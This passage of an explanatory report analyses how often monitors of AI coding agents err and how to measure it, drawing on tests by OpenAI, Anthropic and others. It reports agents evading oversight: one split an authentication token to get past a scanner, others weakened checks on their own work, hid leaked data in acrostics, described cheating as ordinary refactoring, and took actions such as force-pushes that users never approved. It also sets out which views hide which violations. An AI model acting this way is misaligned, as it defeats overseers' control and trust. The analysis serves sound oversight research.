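*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same six-cell table for medical tests. It also recommends a separate table for missing and invalid results, which for a monitor would include runs during which it crashed. If the reviewers can't decide some runs either, the table needs a third row and has nine cells. Transluce handled this kind of doubt by telling its judge to treat cases of unknown severity as not severe. That rule guards against exaggeration, but it may make the reported share of severe cases too low.

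A tester who can't review every run can estimate the six cells by sampling the flagged, cleared and undecided runs separately. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* extends the Begg and Greenes correction to "suspect" results in this way. If a review of 98 of the camera's 980 undecided cars found 8 speeding, the estimate for all 980 would be 80.

Machine-learning researchers call the use of classifiers that may abstain *selective classification*. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) defines two measures they use, *coverage* as the share of cases that the classifier decides and *risk* as the share of those decisions that are wrong. The camera has 2% coverage and zero risk. The paper advises against interpreting risk when the classifier has decided fewer than 50 cases, and the camera decided only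 20. The proof that a correct monitor makes no wrong decisions justifies more confidence in the camera than the test alone would.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes risk as the chance of a "silent" failure, an error in a decision the system accepted. Risk alone can't show which of two monitors is better, because a monitor can lower it by abstaining more often. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares systems at the same coverage. The table makes this comparison for the camera with and without the noisy timer the office added earlier.

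| Equipment | Cars left undecided | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | All that read "70 or less" | 2% | 0% |
| Camera | None, the rest are passed | 100% | 8% |
| Camera and timer | Those that set off only the timer | 88% | 0.9% |
| Camera and timer | None | 100% | 5.3% |

At full coverage, the timer reduces the risk from 8% to 5.3%, although comparing the first row with the last would suggest that it made the system worse.

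Researchers can vary how confident a classifier must be before it decides, plot risk against coverage, and they often summarise the resulting curve by the area under it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that a related summary, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, favours classifiers that are already accurate when they decide every case. Such a summary can therefore hide how well a classifier chooses when to abstain. Risk also combines false alarms with missed violations, so it can't replace the six cells.

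### Rates per event, per run and per deployment

An error rate also needs a unit. Suppose a company uses a monitor at ten sites, with 1,000 runs at each site and 50 events in each run. Every run complies with the rule, but the monitor raises 500 false alarms across the 500,000 events.

| How the false alarms are distributed | Events with a false alarm | Runs with one | Sites with one |
|---|---|---|---|
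| One in each of 500 runs, spread over all sites | 0.1% | 5% | 100% |
| Fifty in each of 10 runs, all at one site | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

The alarm rate per event determines how many alarms the staff receive, while the rate per run determines how often alarms interrupt somebody's work. The rate of missed violations also depends on the unit. If a run contains five forbidden actions and the monitor catches only the last, it has caught 20% of the actions but 100% of the violating runs, so the rate per run doesn't reflect any damage done by the first four actions.

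The error rate also depends on which runs are counted. Transluce found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their own work in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset. But many sessions had no required review or other check that an agent could evade. If only half had one, the rate among those would be 3.8%.

Almost half of these severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules about code review. The rate per user could therefore be quite different, and another group of users might produce a different rate per session. Clustering like this also makes the rule of three less reliable, because the rule assumes that the sampled runs are independent. Three hundred clean runs from one user provide less evidence about the whole deployment than 300 from different users.

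### From a test to everyday use

Tests with planted violations usually have a much higher rate of violations than ordinary use, because testers would otherwise need an enormous number of runs to catch enough violations. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on this rate, so it will usually be much higher in such a test than in ordinary use.

The share caught and the false positive rate can carry over from the test, provided that the runs of each kind resemble those in use and the labels are correct. With imperfect labels, Foody shows, even these rates appear to change with the base rate. One of his simulated classifiers catches 80% of positive cases and has a false positive rate of 20%, and the labels are independently wrong 10% of the time. His formulas give these results for the classifier's apparent performance:

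| True share of violations | Apparent share caught |
|---|---|
| 50% | 74% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 25% |

In the middle row, 1,000 runs include 100 violations. The labels correctly mark 90 of these as violations, but also mark 90 complying runs as violations. The classifier flags 72 of the 90 real violations and 18 of the 90 complying runs, or 90 of the 180 runs labelled as violations. When violations are rarer still, most of the runs labelled as violations comply, and each one that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged is counted as a miss.

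Precision in everyday use is easier to measure directly, because reviewers can investigate a random sample of the alarms that the monitor raises during that use. They don't need to know how common violations are or what happened in the unflagged runs.

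## How often do monitors of AI agents err when they see only part of a run?

In three tests, the monitor that approves or blocks commands in Anthropic's coding agent missed about 6%, 17% and 81% of violations. The tests differed in the violations they contained and in how much of each run reached the monitor, so even this one monitor has no single error rate.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or search the web. A run includes these calls, their results, the messages between user and agent, and often the model's written reasoning, called its *chain of thought*. A monitor, usually another language model, reads part of the run and decides whether to raise an alarm.

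| What the monitor receives | A violation this view can hide |
|---|---|
| One action at a time | A forbidden result built up from steps that look harmless |
| All actions and tool results | Deliberately poor work that looks like an honest mistake |
| Actions without tool results | An invented job number that looks like one the agent looked up |
| Written reasoning only | An action that the reasoning never mentions |
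| Final answer only | Reliance on a hint that only the reasoning mentions |
| A shortened transcript | A task the user never asked for, if the user's request is in the missing part |

Even a monitor that reads the full transcript sees only part of a run. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) points out that nobody can inspect everything that goes into a language model's reasoning, so a monitor has to rely on outputs and a few internal signals.

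### Single actions and whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers while working on a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner did not receive the token in one piece.

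Programmers often split and join strings, so a monitor that checks each step separately would find the same step in many innocent runs, though few of those runs contain the whole sequence. The model's reasoning and its comments to the user also included explicit statements that it was getting round the scanner, so a monitor with access to either would have had direct evidence.

OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the run and alert the user. The company tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that all the misses were of low severity, but it gives no counts. The replays also don't measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions,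 so there were presumably some false alarms.

Runtime verification has methods for checking rules about sequences. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a tool called TemporalGuard that translates a conversation's messages into true-or-false statements and checks them against temporal-logic rules about the past. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies formal monitoring of tool calls on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. A tool called Agent-C stops an agent from generating a tool call that would break a rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents using Agent-C followed the rules 100% of the time on several benchmarks.

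A score of 100% means that the agents kept the rules as written, provided the program received the right events. For example, a rule may allow an agent to delete something only after the user has approved. A formal monitor can check that order exactly, but something still has to decide whether "clean up old branches" counts as approval. If a language model makes that decision and gets it wrong, the formal monitor will give a definite but incorrect verdict, as it would with a corrupted event.

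*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) splits each clause of a policy into conditions on place, time and the meaning of text, and gives each type its own monitor. The time monitor agreed with a reference monitor at every step. This suggests that it applies the timing rules correctly, but is not evidence of how well the system interprets text.

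### What Anthropic's approval classifier sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change, and they accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes having a language model, the *classifier*, decide instead. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

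Auto mode lets agents read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check by the classifier. Every other action goes through a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower check with reasoning then reviews whatever the filter flags.

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Quick filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
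| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through some violations that the filter had caught. The miss rate of 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out violations that nobody noticed.

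A false positive rate of 0.4% gives about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 200 checked actions, if errors are independent. Each false alarm does little harm, because the agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and can try another way. The system calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to a force-push, a command that can overwrite the project's history. The classifier had both the user's words and the command, so these were errors of judgement. In other cases, the restricted view leaves out information the classifier needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the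 classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

### Later tests of the same system

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one approval request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

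The testers could read the whole command, so inattention probably explains most of their misses. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may also have been less careful than usual because the code wasn't their own.

Human review would have added little to auto mode's classifier in this test. The testers caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed and 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. The commands it missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

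In a separate test, the research company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic added explicit rules about handling data and gave it more context, including whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. Missing information probably caused some of the earlier misses, since the same upload command can be routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. But the new rules may account for part of the improvement. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either test.

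besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much less favourable test, with 128 scenarios about tasks such as deleting old branches and restarting services. The scenarios varied in how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 violations, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions, or 19.8%.

Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier. For those, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false positive rate 31.9%. This implies that, of the 115 missed violations, the classifier missed 64 and the other 51 never reached it, so a better classifier with the same inputs could have prevented at most 64 of the misses. These results are less certain than they look, because another language model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and it is often debatable whether a vague request covers a particular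 action. The website is also a secondary source for the study.

### Actions alone or with the reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that see different parts of the same agent's run. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, performs a task, and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer or whether Astra cheated on a coding task. All the monitors see the task. One also sees Astra's reasoning, another sees its actions and their results, and a third sees both.

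OpenAI uses a test suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, with a score called *g-mean²*. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate = (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't show which error is more common. A monitor that misses 40% of violations and flags 10% of complying runs scores 0.54, and so does one that misses 10% of violations and flags 40% of complying runs.

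On average across the tests, monitors that received the agent's reasoning did substantially better than those that received only its actions. This agrees with earlier work by Baker and colleagues, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites as evidence that reasoning can help monitors catch more misbehaviour. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the reasoning. But if a model deliberately does badly on a test, its actions may look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability.

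Final answers reveal less than the reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), researchers gave reasoning models misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model acknowledged a hint's influence in its reasoning, it did not do so in its answer. For two of the models, the figure was over 90%. Models acknowledged the influence in the answer alone in only 0.5% of cases. In another 11.8%, they acknowledged it in neither, so a monitor that saw both would still lack direct evidence.

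In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure two properties of written reasoning. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and *legibility* is whether a person can follow it. A monitor lacks information when coverage is poor and has trouble using it when legibility is poor. The researchers found that several leading models did well on both measures, but they didn't test models that were trying to hide something.

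OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability was lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes most of the drop in reasoning-only monitors' scores to Astra's shorter reasoning, which is sometimes almost empty and often omits or weakens the evidence the monitor needs. On some tests, the difference disappeared when the two models' reasoning was equally long.

It remained on other tests. In a test of whether a patient's opinion had influenced a medical answer, Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe cheating as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol more often described it as bypassing a constraint. The monitor had some evidence of Astra's cheating but was less likely to recognise it than Sol's.

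Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra than on Sol, but this doesn't always mean that Astra was more open. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. In another test, Sol's lower score came mostly from two missed violations. The score therefore depends on both the agent's behaviour and the monitor's skill, and a few cases can change it.

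OpenAI also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This comparison is hard to interpret if Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect than Sol's. For example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that Astra committed two thirds as many violations as Sol.

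### Can more context make a monitor worse?

An ideal monitor never loses accuracy by receiving more evidence, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove this for a monitor that receives an agent's reasoning as well as its instructions. They also limit how much accuracy the monitor can gain:

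0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(2*I*).

Here *I* is the *mutual information* between the reasoning and the violation, given the instructions. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about whether the agent breaks the rule. If *I* is 0, the reasoning can't help. If it is 0.02 in natural units (nats), which the formula assumes, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

An agent's reasoning can contain information about its output but none about the violation. For example, its notes might reveal which algorithm it will use but not whether it will also copy the test answers into its program.

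In this analysis, real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. An *information gap* arises when the monitor misinterprets the reasoning and so predicts the wrong output. An *elicitation error* arises when the monitor would fail to recognise the violation even if it knew the output. The information gap concerns text the monitor can see, not events outside its view. A monitor that is the same model as the agent has no information gap, though it may share the agent's blind spots. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to be the larger problem for current models.

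A real monitor can do worse with more evidence because it may fail to disregard misleading material. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) had a monitor judge whether answers followed a set of principles, once with the agent's reasoning and once without. In some cases the monitor flagged a violation from the answer alone but judged the answer compliant after reading the agent's justification. Even strong monitors sometimes did this. The net effect of including the reasoning depends on how many such errors it causes and how many violations the monitor catches only because of it.

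When Anthropic designed auto mode, it found that adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse overall at recognising actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Anthropic thinks that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the verdict. But removing the user's messages as well was a mistake, because the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, even though it missed the fewest violations of any version.

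OpenAI's monitors did better when they saw the model's reasoning, while Anthropic's did better when they didn't see the agent's messages. These results are compatible because the two companies added different text and looked for different violations. The reasoning may be the only evidence that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. The user's request and the command are the main evidence of whether the user agreed to a deletion, and the agent's own account may just be an excuse.

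Reasoning can also cause false alarms. In OpenAI's coding test, Sol's reasoning included temporary hacks that it later reversed. Some of these runs complied with the rule, but the monitor flagged them because the reasoning looked suspicious.

Shortening a transcript can also change what an action appears to mean. When Claude Code passes part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction looks like a user message in the second agent's transcript. A monitor that sees only that transcript would treat the task as authorised. Claude Code's auto mode therefore also checks the instruction when the first agent issues it, while the user's original request is still visible.

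### Missing information or poor judgement?

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples, pairing each violation with an acceptable response to the same request. The models' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The monitors often missed cases in which a cue in the request had swayed the answer. When monitors had to quote evidence, they missed fewer overt safety violations but raised many more false alarms.

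Training a monitor on one kind of violation didn't help it catch others. Training a small model on insecure code cut its miss rate on that category from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but its miss rate on code that exploited loopholes in the task rose to 86%.

When a monitor errs on this benchmark, it isn't always clear whether it lacked information or judged poorly. The researchers counted an answer as swayed only if the same model had answered correctly without the cue, but the monitor never saw the answer given without the cue. A monitor that could solve the problem itself might still become suspicious when a wrong answer matched the cue.

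*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates the two causes with tests whose best possible score is known. In these tests, an assistant serves several customers and sometimes gives one customer's data to another. The monitor receives a request and the assistant's answer, and must decide whether the answer is a leak. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, and the limit on error rates described earlier determines its maximum.

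| What a leaked value looks like | Best possible score | Average of language models | Main cause of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly like the customer's own data | 50% | About 50% | Missing information |
| A plausible value that only the test's designer knows to be a leak | 100% | 49.8% | Missing background knowledge |
| The wrong kind of value, such as a blood type for an address | 100% | 60.9% | Poor judgement |

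In the first row, no monitor could do better than chance. In the last row, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the best of nine language models scored only 70%. The average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when Xu added one sentence telling the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind. That sentence made no difference when the leaked value looked like the customer's own.

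A monitor needs a second run to detect a leak of that kind. The operator can change the other customer's data and repeat the request. If the answer changes, and answers don't also vary for other reasons, that data must have influenced it. Xu tested monitors with and without this evidence, and with and without an explicit rule for using it.

| Evidence | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
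| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run with the other customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Under the rule in the first row, the monitor had to imagine the second run. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the other rows, evidence alone wasn't enough either, because many monitors didn't use it properly until they had an explicit rule.

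Transcript length affected monitors' results only when they had the evidence needed to decide. Monitors that saw a single run stayed at about 50% as runs grew from 2 to 64 turns. When monitors also had the second run and the rule, two of seven models did worse on longer transcripts, by up to 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed level or improved. The longer transcripts contained the same deciding evidence, but those two models used it less well.

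Xu also let monitors answer that they couldn't verify a case. This was the only justified verdict in undecidable cases, but monitors chose it just 12.6% of the time on average. One model approved 98% of the leaks, while another blocked 81% of the clean answers. A language-model monitor may therefore raise false alarms or miss violations in undecidable cases even when it can leave them open.

The tests are artificial and included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the percentages may not apply to current monitors. Undecidable cases were also hard to construct. Two language models approved an earlier version of the benchmark, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the request. Correcting this flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

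Comparing two runs requires deciding how much of each answer to include. Xu compared a narrow view, limited to the requested item, with a broad view of the whole answer. If a customer asks for an address and the assistant's reply also mentions another customer's appointment, only the broad view includes the appointment.

| View | Leaks in the requested item caught | Leaks elsewhere in the answer caught | Clean answers flagged |
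|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

The broad view causes false alarms because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice, and each extra part of the answer can add another harmless difference. An operator can reduce these false alarms without narrowing the view by comparing the facts in the answers rather than the wording.
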